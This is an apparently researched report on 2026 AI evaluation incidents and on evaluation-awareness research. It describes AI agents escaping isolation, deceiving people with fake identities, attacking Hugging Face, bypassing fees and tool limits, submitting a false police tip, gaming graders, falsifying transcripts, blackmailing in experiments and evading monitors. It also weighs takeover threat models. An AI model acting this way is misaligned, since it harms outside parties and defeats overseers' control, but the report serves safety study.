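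Claude Opus 5.5 did not attack at all, but this result may overstate how much newer models have improved. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether newer models behaved better because of improved training or because they recognized that they were being evaluated. Järviniemi and colleagues suspect that this awareness explains part of the improvement, since Opus 5.5 more often wrote that it might be in a test of its alignment. They left OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra out of this experiment because it recognized the simulation too often for the results to be reliable.

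Anthropic published its own analysis the same day. It called the use of fake identities "a severe form of dishonesty", as Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Identities* (2026) reports. This is harsher than its September finding, when it said Claude had never tried to conceal evidence of its actions in the other four incidents. In AISI's test, the model had altered a public record after someone questioned it.

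AISI, which ran the test, and the company that built the model have done most of the published analysis, and they shared findings as they worked. A few researchers at each could read the unredacted transcripts. In August, AISI announced that it also wanted METR to do an outside review, but the two had not yet settled its scope. By October, AISI was giving METR the transcripts and other access for the review.

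### Anthropic's tests on ordinary websites

Claude models had also been taking unintended actions in far more ordinary work. After the July incidents, Anthropic widened its search of transcripts to include tests in which it gives Claude the internet on purpose, to grade it on real-world tasks. The company looked first for anything as serious as the earlier break-ins and found nothing, then searched for milder cases. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published on October 9, describes four kinds of behavior:

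- exploiting a basic software flaw to run commands on a server;
- submitting a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have;
- getting around a fee or an access token (a digital pass) to reach restricted data;
- using link-shortening services to evade limits on the tool with which it fetched web pages.

Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds*, reports that the server belonged to a university and that in one of the data cases Claude queried a state agency's database without paying. Some of the other websites also belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic notified each agency and briefed the White House. It judges the real-world impact minimal and the cases much less severe than the security incidents. That may be right, but Rijo points out that the company doesn't give the number of cases, the number of transcripts it reviewed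 or the share of runs affected. Without those figures, readers can't tell whether these were rare accidents or a regular part of testing.

The case that attracted the most attention involved Claude Haiku 4.5, which was assigned to think up example tasks for randomly selected web pages and carry them out. On July 18 it reached a Philadelphia police page about an unsolved murder, with a form for tips. It wrote that it might have information and said it recalled "seeing someone matching the description in the area", though the page did not describe a perpetrator. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), the instructions prohibited logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, making purchases and submitting anything destructive, but did not prohibit submitting forms.

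Anthropic attributes most of the October cases to what it calls persistence, meaning that Claude works around a restriction when it can't complete a task. The tip doesn't seem to fit this explanation, because nothing appears to have blocked the model. It invented a plausible use for a web form and carried it out, much as its assignment asked. A person would have seen immediately that they shouldn't practice on a murder inquiry. The list of prohibitions didn't cover this situation, so preventing the tip depended on the model's judgment.

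The police website marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it to investigators. The department learned of the tip only on October 7, 81 days after it was submitted, when Anthropic told them. The department then found the tip in its records and issued a statement calling the delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) also quotes the department's reminder that such cases involve "real victims, grieving families and investigators".

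The delay was partly because Anthropic was not watching this kind of work closely. In its August account of its security changes, Anthropic wrote that its monitoring of internal agents had not covered evaluations. It had watched some high-risk tests live but generally ran automated reviews on only a sample of transcripts afterward. In addition, the review that found most of the October cases began with security tests, and a small model practicing on web forms would not have looked urgent.

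The rules Anthropic announced in August had the same gap. They took cyber evaluations offline by default, but Haiku's task had nothing to do with hacking. In October the company turned off live internet access in all its internal evaluations until it has confirmed that its monitoring will "reliably catch behaviors like these". It says its new tools blocked every case in the report. This is a necessary check but an easy one, because Anthropic already knew about those cases.

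### What the outsiders had agreed to

None of the outsiders had agreed to take part in a test, though some had arguably invited contact from strangers. Open-source maintainers ask the public for code, and police use a form to ask the public for information, so both receive some useless submissions and have ways of handling them. But a maintainer who agrees to read bad code hasn't agreed to be deceived by a set of false identities, and the police form is meant for people who know something about a killing. Other outsiders had effectively refused in advance. GitHub confirmed that some of the agents' actions in AISI's test broke its terms of service, and owners who charge a fee or require an access token have set conditions for sharing their data.

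AISI could not have asked the maintainer for permission, because nobody knew that the agent would choose that project. Tests with an open connection generally have this problem, because evaluators can't get consent from people they can't identify beforehand. They can get consent only by restricting where the agent may act, for instance to websites whose owners have agreed to take part. Anthropic could have done this fairly easily for the form-filling task, since it was selecting the pages itself. It could also have used copies of real pages, which would have required no one else's cooperation.

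Evaluators who haven't asked people beforehand can at least tell them promptly. AISI published its report on August 4, a week after the alert. Before then, it worked with GitHub to remove what the agents had left behind and to notify the users the agents had contacted. Anthropic told the Philadelphia police two days before publishing. It did not name the affected organizations, both at their request and to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems, but the police department chose to identify itself.

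Each burden was small, but outsiders take on extra work and risk for a test that benefits evaluators and developers, and they can't take precautions against a test they don't know about. If the spam filter had let the tip through, detectives might have spent time looking for a witness who did not exist.

### What tests lose by going offline

There are good reasons to keep some tests connected to the internet. AISI wants to know what a model could do for a capable attacker, who would have internet access. An agent that can't download the tools it needs may get a low score, and someone may then approve the model for release because of that score. Offline tests of ordinary web use can also mislead, because real sites contain broken forms and unexpected restrictions that a designer wouldn't think to include in a copy. A newer reason comes from GPT-6 Astra. If the most capable models recognize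 simulations too easily, their good behavior in a simulation becomes weak evidence of how they will behave outside it.

But a model with a real connection may still not treat its surroundings as real. Mythos 5 was on the live internet when it called the people it was deceiving "personas". AISI's researchers later reproduced the attack repeatedly in a simulation, with no risk to any maintainer, but they had the transcript of the original incident to work from. Anthropic admits that before its own incidents, it had never tested a security exercise that both mixed signs of simulation and reality and had no solution within its scope. A live test may reveal a failure that nobody has imagined, even if simulations can reproduce it well once it is known.

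Evaluators can reduce what they lose by testing offline if they interpret the results differently. Järviniemi and colleagues advise them to treat bad behavior as important evidence even when the model has said it is in a simulation, partly because some models say this in real use too. Passing an offline test is weaker evidence than failing one, especially when the model has recognized the test.

AISI requires a justification for internet access in cyber tests and is adding fine-grained network controls, live monitoring and checks that the agent can solve each task by the intended route. These measures follow the principle, stated in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (AISI, 2026), that the test environment must prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected. Anthropic also allows exceptions to its offline rule for outside evaluators of unreleased models. It works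 with them to determine whether they can reliably detect and stop a run in which the model leaves its scope.

Anthropic's October cases show that letting agents read the internet but not post to it would not be a safe enough compromise. Claude used link shorteners to get around the limits of a tool meant for fetching pages, and a read-only rule would still allow an agent to query a database without paying for it. A list of permitted sites, with a monitor to check that the agent keeps to it, would be safer.

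Evaluators who must justify an internet connection at least have to specify what it is for. AISI's agents needed to download tools, which the institute could have supplied from an approved list. Haiku needed web pages to practice on, and neither task required the ability to message strangers.

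## OpenAI in July 2026: stopping and restarting tests after early warnings

AISI stopped all its runs within an hour of its first alert. OpenAI received three warnings in about six weeks. It paused its security tests after the third, then restarted them within days, before it understood what the warnings meant.

In July 2026, OpenAI models under test got past their isolation and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. The test was ExploitGym, a set of 898 capture-the-flag tasks that each require an agent to exploit a specified software flaw. The classifiers were off, as usual. About 95% of the agents involved ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent and did not intend to release. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

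### Three warnings

The first warning came in late May. According to OpenAI's technical report of August 26, an internal team saw an agent reaching the internet without permission and exchanging messages with agents that should have been isolated from it. OpenAI has not said whom the team told. The behavior continued through June.

On June 27, a security monitor flagged suspicious activity inside the research network. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run and recognized that the agents were exchanging messages. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run. Their advice is understandable because a hacking test will produce signs of hacking, but the activity wasn't permissible just because it came from a test. The agents had gained administrator control of a shared internal service the day before, and OpenAI didn't discover this until July 5.

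OpenAI discovered this when it did because the agents' heavy use had crashed the service late on July 4. Responders took the service offline, revoked the agents' credentials, rebuilt the service and reported the flaw to its manufacturer. They dealt with the security flaw quickly and thoroughly, but the leaders responsible for the response did not know about the agents' messages or grasp their significance, although two other groups in the company had seen them. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a shorter summary published with the technical report, mentions the sighting in May but not the decision of June 27.

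The on-call staff could at least have recommended stopping the tests in June. In July, the incident's leaders could have kept them closed, but lacked the information that would have given them a reason to.

### The restart

OpenAI approved a restart on July 7, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organizations. Researchers then launched tens of thousands of agents, some with enough budget to run for days. Agents were on the internet again by 00:06 UTC, about three hours after the earliest of the new runs that METR examined began.

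Neither OpenAI nor METR says who approved the restart or what evidence that person saw. OpenAI had blocked the known route, and its timeline lists three failed attempts to reach outside addresses on July 6. Those failures are weak evidence that the agents could no longer get out, since even a route that worked half the time would fail three times in a row about one time in eight. The agents soon found other routes.

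The repair also left the model unchanged, and restoring only the software is not enough when the model has learned from the fault. OpenAI had trained the model during the weeks when agents could exchange messages and get online, and later found that some of this training had rewarded cheating and probing its environment. Rebuilding the service deleted the old messages, but the model soon found a new way to send messages.

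A restart should therefore have required evidence about the model as well as the service. OpenAI could have searched earlier transcripts for how long the agents had been getting out and what they had done, which would probably have connected the May and June observations. It could also have let the same model attack the rebuilt service on a network with no path to the outside. Then it could have begun with a small batch under live monitoring, as in a canary release. A small batch might have missed the problem, because fewer agents would have been looking for a way out, but the monitoring would have helped. OpenAI estimates that the system it has since installed would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face.

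These checks would have taken time, and OpenAI uses such tests to decide what safeguards a model needs before release. But the main model in this case was not going to be released, so no launch depended on its score.

### Hugging Face noticed first

The agents broke into Hugging Face's systems on July 11. Hugging Face shut them out on July 13 and disclosed the intrusion on July 16. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Models Breach Hugging Face During Cyber Evaluation* reports that, at the time of the disclosure, the company knew an autonomous agent was responsible but not which model the agent used. On July 17, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to find out whether the intrusion had affected OpenAI's data.

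OpenAI's own alert came at 12:03 UTC on July 19, but nobody connected it with Hugging Face at first. Responders began stopping the runs at 17:37, more than five and a half hours later. In the meantime, agents gained administrator control of one of OpenAI's research clusters. On July 20, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored, and Hugging Face recognized two of them as ones it had already replaced. In its first public announcement the next day, OpenAI (2026) wrote that its security team had discovered the activity internally. This was true of the July 19 alert, but Hugging Face had ended the intrusion six days before that alert, without knowing whose tests had caused it.

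Stopping the model everywhere took even longer. OpenAI had blocked new ExploitGym runs by July 20 and reported on July 23 that it had shut down all work using that family of models. On July 29, it found and shut down one more version.

### Tasks with no known solution

The 898 ExploitGym tasks included 198 (22%) that no OpenAI model had solved. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed in their messages, so an unsolved task was roughly 47 times as likely to come up as a solved one.

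An agent given an impossible task eventually runs out of legitimate approaches and, if it keeps going, has only illegitimate ones left. The internal model rarely gave up, and its agents were more likely to join the exchange of messages when OpenAI let them reason for longer. OpenAI now describes the impossible tasks as "without a safe exit". In Anthropic's experiment, a Claude model gave up within four turns once it could do so without penalty, which suggests that an exit might have helped.

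According to METR, ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30 to 40% of its targets can't be exploited in the intended way. OpenAI's models had failed on only 22%, and even those tasks weren't necessarily impossible. The models may have used a forbidden method in some of their earlier successes, because OpenAI's version of the test checked only the answer.

Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce correct answers without doing the tasks, and they could have submitted those answers for full marks. But the instructions stated that other methods would fail, and agents that had read the ExploitGym paper expected a grader to check. They kept looking for a way to fool a check that did not exist. METR analyzed 100 agents that joined the attack on Hugging Face during its busiest hour of recruitment and found that 97 were seeking information about the grader or access to it, and 89 were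 seeking solutions or records of other attempts. In July, OpenAI had emphasized the search for solutions.

Impossible tasks can't be the whole explanation. If the tens of thousands of agents were spread evenly over the tasks, several thousand would have had an unsolved one, but only about 1,200 agents joined the exchange. The missing safeguards also mattered. In a later OpenAI experiment, agents were more than 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure when they ran with ChatGPT's standard instructions and software.

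Removing the 198 tasks would not solve the problem either, because impossible tasks also arise by accident. During training on May 8, an agent had to complete a spreadsheet using linked documents, but it had no internet access to open them. It tried to break out. OpenAI admits it can't guarantee that every task in a large training run is solvable, so it is expanding training that rewards models for identifying a broken task, asking for clarification or stopping.

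### What METR and Redwood Research found

Two METR employees and one from Redwood Research spent a total of six days at OpenAI. They found that the 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had taken part in the attack on Hugging Face. Agents often wrote that the attack was outside their task. A few refused to join, but ethical doubts rarely changed what the others did.

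No agent alerted a human. The investigators found only three to six cases in which an agent considered it, and one of those agents noted that there was no user to tell. Hundreds of agents therefore knew about the attack for days before anyone at OpenAI did. Giving agents a way to report problems would take little effort, but it might not have helped much without training, because these agents so rarely considered reporting.

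We can learn much less from the investigation about OpenAI's decisions. OpenAI set the investigation period as June 26 to July 13, and all but one of the transcripts the investigators saw dated from July 7 or later, after the restart. The investigators had also agreed not to assess OpenAI's safeguards, response or planned fixes.

METR is open about other weaknesses in its investigation. OpenAI could remove any non-public information except the basic terms of the investigation, though METR says it noted any removal important to its conclusions. METR also did not want to discourage companies from inviting outsiders in, and it admits that this influenced some drafting choices. AI agents did most of the analysis because the transcripts were so long. These analysis agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, and METR can't rule out that they misled it. At least 96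 of about 1,300 transcripts contained entries that the agents under test had falsified, though the known cases were small trials.

The evidence about the agents is nonetheless fairly complete. OpenAI estimated that the first 285 or so transcripts contained only about 30% of the relevant activity. After METR pointed out the gap, OpenAI supplied enough to cover a little over 90% of what the agents wrote to each other that week.

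Only OpenAI has examined its decision to restart the tests, and it has published little about it. OpenAI wrote in its technical report that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", but in the summary released the same day it wrote that they "should have". In August it said it was still reviewing how it had handled the warnings. *METR and Redwood Offer Holy #%^@ Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack* (2026), by the blogger TheZvi, criticized OpenAI's report for its lack of self-reflection about decision making and safety culture. The criticism is fair, because readers can follow the agents' actions almost minute by minute but can't find out who let the tests resume, or why.

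### Who may run what now

After the incident, OpenAI cut off access to the internal model, even for its own researchers. The company also paused work in its research clusters that let its most advanced models run code or use tools with internet access. It then decided separately whether each type of work could resume, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). It did not automatically clear cyber evaluations that seemed less risky.

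For two weeks, OpenAI also paused one form of training on its latest models intended for release, and in late August its largest planned run of that kind was still on hold. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that this was the first time the company had paused parts of development over safety. OpenAI told reporters that the new safeguards were not a direct reaction to Hugging Face. It had separately found that Astra, a model then in development, might have critical hacking abilities.

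Models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol may now train or take tests with tools only if a monitor watches their reasoning and actions. OpenAI estimates that this adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of running the models it monitors. For the most severe alerts, the monitor pages staff, who are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. In June, by contrast, staff let the run continue because they saw no need to stop it.

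How well this rule works will depend on what staff count as a false alarm. The responders on June 27 attributed the activity to a hacking test. If such an explanation is enough to dismiss an alert, that run would have continued under the new rule too.

OpenAI is also writing rules on who can pause a run, isolate a system, notify outsiders and approve a restart. As of August, it had not said who would hold these powers or what evidence a restart would require.

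## What to tell a model about whether the stakes are real

OpenAI's new rules govern what staff do after a test goes wrong. Before a test starts, someone has to decide what the model should know about its situation. Two approaches failed in July 2026. Anthropic had mistakenly said there was no internet access, and AISI had said nothing about leaving real people alone. The alternatives have drawbacks too.

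The choice of what to tell a model matters because a model may behave differently when it recognizes that it is probably in a test. This recognition is called evaluation awareness. A model may mention the test in its reasoning, which researchers call verbalized awareness, or it may recognize the test and write nothing about it. People deciding whether to move a model to the next stage want to know how it will behave in live use, but they may be seeing how it behaves when it thinks it is being graded.

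### The blackmail experiment

In *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Anthropic gave models control of an email account at a fictional company. The emails showed that an executive was having an affair and planned to replace the model that day. Anthropic wrote the scenario so that blackmail looked like the only way to prevent the replacement. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the executive in 86% of runs, and in 96% when it also had a goal that conflicted with the company's plans.

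The researchers then added a notice telling the model that it was in either an evaluation or a real deployment, and that it should consider which before going on. In 500 runs, Claude Opus 4 said it was in an evaluation 64.8% of the time and in a real deployment 21.4% of the time. It didn't commit to either in the other 13.8%. It blackmailed the executive in 55.1% of the runs it said were real and in 6.5% of those it said were evaluations.

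This gap does not prove that believing it was in a test made the model behave better, because the beliefs were not assigned. The runs were grouped by the belief the model stated, with about 107 "real" and 324 "tests". In some runs, the model may have called the situation a test because it was already inclined to decline. Or it may have noticed how conveniently the affair turned up, which could have made it both more suspicious and more careful. Anthropic adds that a model's written reasoning may not reflect the process that produced its actions, so the model may not have held the beliefs it stated.

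The researchers did control the notice itself, so its effect is easier to establish. Based on the percentages, Claude Opus 4 blackmailed in between 16% and 30% of all 500 runs, depending on what it did when it wouldn't say whether the stakes were real. The notice therefore cut blackmail from at least 86% to 30% or less, though it may have worked partly by making the model stop and think.

An experiment on Claude Sonnet 4.5 comes closer to showing causation. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behavior, describes it in *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*. Anthropic's researchers found patterns in the model's internal activity that alignment training had strengthened, many of them associated with fake or suspicious content. When they suppressed some of these patterns, the model mentioned being tested less often and misbehaved more. But a pattern that responds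 to suspicious content may also help a model notice fraud, so suppressing it could worsen its behavior for reasons unrelated to tests.

### When awareness makes behavior worse

Claude Opus 4 behaved better in the runs it called a test. Mythos 5 behaved worse in July 2026, when it used the idea that everything was staged to dismiss its own objection to publishing malicious software. The two models probably had different ideas of what the tester wanted. Opus 4 discovered an affair just before a shutdown, which looks like a test of ethics that a model passes by not using the affair as leverage. Mythos 5 was doing a capture-the-flag task, where the skill being tested is hacking and a model passes by breaking in.

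*Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) provides evidence for this explanation. Hsu and Arnesen, who work at OpenAI, studied six models on long tasks in which an agent encounters a warning, a restriction or an obstacle. All six did worse in tests than in comparable real use, the opposite of what people usually fear. The gap was largest for the models that most often wrote down a wrong guess about the test's purpose. Telling an agent only that it was being evaluated made no significant difference. Telling it the test's purpose changed the results substantially, in one direction when the stated purpose was correct and in the other when it was incorrect.

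The comparison with real use is only as reliable as the match between test and live situations, which is hard to get right. The experiment with stated purposes doesn't depend on that match. If its result holds more widely, evaluators should worry more about what a model infers the test rewards than about whether it detects the test.

Models can learn to think about rewards without anyone intending it. In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026), OpenAI examined a part of its o3 model's training that aimed to improve the model's abilities and came before any safety training. During that period, the share of alignment tests in which the model wrote that its alignment was being tested rose from 2% to 20.6%. The paper uses the broader term "metagaming" for reasoning about how one will be graded or monitored. A model that metagames can correctly recognize a test and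 still be wrong about which answer earns the reward. For example, it may conclude that it should follow every instruction when the test is whether it will refuse a dangerous one.

### How often newer models notice

A system card is the report a company publishes on a new model's abilities and safety tests. Many recent ones discuss evaluation awareness, which is a model's recognition that it is being tested. In October 2025, Anthropic withheld the full results of an expanded set of blackmail tests for Claude Haiku 4.5 (Willison, 2025). The model wrote so often that it was being tested that the company did not trust the results to represent what the model would do in a real emergency.

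Later system cards report similar findings. Anthropic found significantly more verbalized awareness in Claude Sonnet 5 than in earlier models. In June 2026, it also reported significant rates of awareness in Mythos 5, which the model did not always put into words. Apollo Research found signs of awareness in 41.1% of samples from OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra when the model reasoned at length, according to the trade publication Forkast. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports, citing the system card, that GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, showed more signs of awareness than its predecessor. In some tests, the model was also better at evading monitors that read its reasoning.

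A fall in these rates wouldn't necessarily be good news. In one of OpenAI's tests, which gives a model a reason to falsify records, metagaming dropped from 54.9% of runs late in o3's ability training to 2.7% in the released model, and falsification dropped from 95.2% to 0.7%. OpenAI could not yet tell whether the model had acquired better motives or had learned not to write its calculations down.

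Evaluators have tried to solve the problem by making tests more realistic. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) took records of AISI staff using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant, for ordinary work. They summarized each task and reran it in a simulation where another AI model played the user and supplied the results of every command. They then showed three Claude models pairs of sessions, one real and one simulated, and asked which was the test. The best model was right 62% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, and most did worse than chance.

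The models recognized tests of whether they would sabotage safety research much more easily, and often pointed out that the situations were unusually sensitive. The researchers had made the surroundings convincing, but the task still revealed that it was a test. They consider this partly unavoidable, since evaluators want to study dangerous situations that are rare in ordinary use. The models in the study are also from 2025, and newer ones may recognize tests more easily even on routine work.

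### Telling the truth about the stage

A developer can tell the model which stage it is in, so that it doesn't have to reason from a false premise. An agent that knows whether its emails reach real customers can take more care when they do and, when they don't, try things that would otherwise be reckless. Claude Sonnet 4.5 seemed to ask for this policy during its safety tests. *‘I think you’re testing me’* (Nolan, 2025) reports that the model said it thought the researchers were testing it and added, "I'd prefer if we were just honest about what's happening".

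Telling a model the truth about the stakes does little harm to a test of ability, where the evaluator only needs the model to try its best. It may also do little harm to some tests of behavior, since the bare statement had little effect on Hsu and Arnesen's agents. But a blackmail test would reveal little about a model's behavior if the evaluator announced it. And if developers truthfully label every test, a model can infer from a missing label that the stakes are real. A model with bad intentions could then behave well during tests and act on those intentions outside them.

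Developers can also be wrong without knowing it, as in the July incidents, when the prompts were true as far as anyone at Anthropic knew. An honest developer should report what someone has checked, such as a scan that morning that found no outside connection, and leave the model free to notice that something has changed. Even then, the model usually can't verify what it reads. People who want to misuse a released model can also claim to be only running a test, so a model should never rely on that claim alone to do something that would be harmful if the claim were false.

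### Saying nothing

The developer can also make tests as realistic as possible and not tell the model whether the stakes are real. This avoids lying, and if the model can't tell the difference, its behavior in the test should be a fair sample of its behavior in use. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, a paper from OpenAI, describes one way to do this. Researchers take real conversations from a recent model, remove identifying details, and rerun them with the new model before its release. This produces a realistic mix of everyday situations, including ones a test designer wouldn't think of. But it can't include a situation that no earlier model has been in, such as the first time a model has administrator control of a bank's network.

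Models that can't distinguish tests from real use may come to suspect that every situation is a test. Ivanov, a researcher who designs tests to resemble production data, calls this an "acceptable byproduct". That is reasonable if suspicion makes a model more careful, but suspicion would be dangerous in a model like Mythos 5, which took it as permission to do harm while connected to real systems. Developers therefore need to find out what a model does when it suspects a test before they adopt a policy of not telling it whether the stakes are real.

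Not saying whether the stakes are real also leaves the model to guess what the evaluator wants. In Hsu and Arnesen's study, the models that guessed wrong most often had the largest gaps. An evaluator who doesn't mention the stakes should still state the task and its limits clearly.

### Saying something false

Some evaluators have good reasons to tell a model that a simulated situation is real. They can't arrange an actual murder, bank failure or theft of a model to see what an agent does, and a model that knows the scene is fictional may not act as it would in a real one. A model that believes the false statement will also err on the side of caution, and avoiding harm to fictional people does no damage outside the test.

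But developers lose credibility each time models learn that a statement was false, and models can learn this from published research. Suppose a developer says "this is real" in 99 tests for every live case. A model that knows this should give the statement only a 1% chance of being true. In Anthropic's reruns, the line about a live host changed what Mythos 5 did, but it may stop working if future models expect such lines to be false.

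Some models already resist helping with this kind of deception. Souly and colleagues describe a researcher who asked Claude Code to help edit transcripts so that models under test would say they were in real use. Claude Sonnet 4.5 objected to tricking models about their situation and agreed only after the researcher wrote a justification. An early version of Claude Opus 4.5 refused even with the justification. This was one case, but evaluators who rely on AI assistants to build their tests may find the policy harder to carry out.

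Telling a model that a live system is simulated is much harder to defend. An evaluator might do so to overcome the model's reluctance and measure its full capabilities, but could get the same measurement from an actual simulation. If the model acts on the false statement, people outside the test suffer the consequences. Armed forces have a similar problem with exercises on live equipment, and use spoken labels to mark drill messages.

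### Rules that hold whatever the model believes

An evaluator can avoid much of the difficulty by giving the model rules that don't depend on whether its surroundings are real. For example, in August 2026 Anthropic advised writing "You should not access the internet" instead of "You do not have internet access." Anthropic suspects that the second sentence, a claim about the world, led Claude to question whether the systems it saw were real.

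A model could make this mistake even if it reasoned well. Suppose it gives the claim a 99% chance of being true, and then finds a website with details that are five times as likely on the real internet as in a replica. By Bayes' rule, the odds that the website is real rise from 1:99 to 5:99, which is a probability of about 5%. The model would be right to think that the website is probably fake. If the evaluator had written the instruction, the model wouldn't need to decide whether the website was real, because it should stay out of anything that looks like the internet.

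Even a 5% chance that a target is real is too high to ignore if the possible harm is large. Suppose attacking a real company would do 1,000 units of harm and finishing the exercise is worth 1. The expected harm is then 0.05 × 1,000 = 50, or 50 times the gain. At 2%, the lower figure Mythos 5 gave when challenged, it would still be 20 times the gain. To break even, the model would need to be about 99.9% sure that the target was fake. A model can therefore be wrong to attack a target even if it reasonably believes the target is fake, though much of the debate about the July incidents concerned whether the models' beliefs were reasonable.

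In 1,000 such decisions, a model that always stopped would prevent 50 real attacks but give up 950 harmless successes. With these numbers, stopping is clearly worth it. But if the sandbox is so well sealed that the chance of a real target is one in a million, the expected harm is only 0.001, and stopping would spoil the test for almost no benefit. A model that treated every exercise as possibly real might refuse all hacking tests. It would also have to estimate the probability and the harm itself, and a model that interprets evidence selectively can choose convenient estimates.

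Giving the model a list of permitted targets is better than asking it to do this calculation. The evaluator checks in advance that the listed machines are safe to attack, so the model can attack them at full strength and leave everything else alone.

But models don't follow such rules reliably. In the blackmail experiment, Anthropic added direct instructions not to endanger people, use personal affairs as leverage or disclose confidential information. Blackmail by Claude Opus 4 fell from 96% to 37% of runs, and in a second scenario, leaks of secret documents to a competitor fell from 96% to 75%. Scope reminders also stopped working on Mythos 5 within a few turns, and Opus 4.7 took an action that it said it wasn't authorized to take.

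Newer results are better but harder to interpret. OpenAI built a test based on the Hugging Face incident that gives a model a difficult or impossible task and records whether it goes beyond the permitted target. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without its usual safeguards and that GPT-6 Astra never did. By then, the incident was public and OpenAI knew what it was trying to prevent. GPT-6 Astra also recognizes many tests as tests, and Forkast reports that AISI got it to carry out supply-chain attacks using fake identities in other simulations. A week after releasing the model, OpenAI revised its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) to explain that observing no failures does not establish that the model is reliable across settings.

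Written rules can be combined with any policy on what to tell a model about whether the stakes are real. They also need a closed network and a monitor as backup in case the model breaks them.

### Claude's constitution and statements a model could trust

Anthropic describes how it wants its models to think and behave in a document called Claude's constitution. The version published in January 2026 asks Claude to behave consistently whether or not anyone is testing or observing it. When Claude meets an obstacle during a long task, the constitution asks it to be especially careful about concluding that a situation is unreal or that a safeguard doesn't apply. Claude should consider what the stakes would be if the situation were real, and err on the side of caution.

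That principle is close to the expected-loss argument, and it nearly describes what Mythos 5 failed to do six months later. Anthropic uses the constitution in training, so the principle was available to the model in some form, but training had not made the model keep following it through hundreds of actions in pursuit of a flag.

Anthropic makes a looser commitment. It says it cares about being honest with Claude, but weighs this against the need to test Claude in artificial scenarios that would be dangerous or impractical to stage for real. It hopes to find ways to help Claude trust Anthropic when it matters. This allows deceptive tests and, for now, gives Claude no way to recognize those occasions when trust matters.

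In *Being honest with AIs* (2025), the researcher Lukas Finnveden proposed that a company could choose a special string of text and publicly commit never to lie in a message that contains it. The company would have to stop users from inserting the string and make sure that its models knew about the commitment. It could still run deceptive tests without the string, so it wouldn't have to choose between realistic tests and being believed in an emergency.

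Such a channel would be useful for telling an agent that a system is live, or that it can abandon a task without penalty. But a promise not to lie doesn't prevent mistakes. In July, Anthropic could have attached the string in good faith to the mistaken statement that there was no internet access, and the models would have had even more reason to dismiss evidence that there was. A company could reduce this risk by reserving the string for messages that make a model more careful and for facts that someone has just verified.

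### The first try that counts

The hardest case for any of these policies is a model that follows the rules only when it has little to gain by breaking them. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest researchers to warn that advanced AI could escape human control, argued in *AGI Ruin* (2022) that developers will have to make such a system safe on the "first critical try". The philosopher Joe Carlsmith analyzed the idea in *On "first critical tries" in AI alignment* (2024). The argument depends on four premises, some better supported than others.

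The argument begins with the assumption that AI systems will at some point have a real opportunity to do irreversible harm on a vast scale. Yudkowsky has in mind a system that could kill everyone. Carlsmith considers situations in which AIs could take control if they tried, and distinguishes a single system that could do it alone from many systems that would have to coordinate or might all make the same choice separately. People can make such an opportunity less likely by declining to give any one system so much power, but this protects them less when copies of one model do much of the world's work. The 1,200 agents that exchanged messages at OpenAI had nowhere near that much power, but they showed that copies can organize themselves.

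The argument then assumes that nobody can directly test what a model would do with a real chance to cause a catastrophe. If evaluators gave a model that chance and the model took it, their test would cause the catastrophe, so all the evidence must come from safer situations. This assumption is almost true by definition for catastrophes, but it doesn't apply to harms on the scale of the 2026 incidents, which people could survive and study.

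A further premise is that the model can distinguish the safe situations from the dangerous one. Souly and colleagues' results support this for high-stakes tasks, but not for routine work. The largest opportunities may also be the hardest to fake, because a model trying to take control of something would first check whether its commands had any effect.

The argument also holds only if the model's good behavior in safe situations depends on their being safe. A model may refuse to steal a password to avoid harming anyone or to avoid being caught, and an ordinary test can't distinguish the two. OpenAI's researchers warn that a model of the second kind would behave well only where it believes someone is monitoring it. The suppression experiment on Claude Sonnet 4.5 suggests that some good behavior depends on recognizing a test. Hsu and Arnesen's six models, by contrast, did better in real use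 than in tests. This premise is the least settled, and whether it holds may vary by model.

If all of this is right, a model could pass every test and still fail the first time failure is irreversible, so a perfect test record is not enough evidence of safety. Yudkowsky thinks the model will probably fail, but that conclusion requires further arguments.

The main reply is that developers can raise the stakes gradually instead of jumping from harmless tests to the highest stakes. Each new situation then differs only a little from those in which the model has already behaved well, and early failures are small enough to learn from. If a model completes 3,000 independent tasks at one level without a failure, developers can be 95% confident that its failure rate on similar tasks is below one in 1,000. They can then move to slightly more serious tasks and count again.

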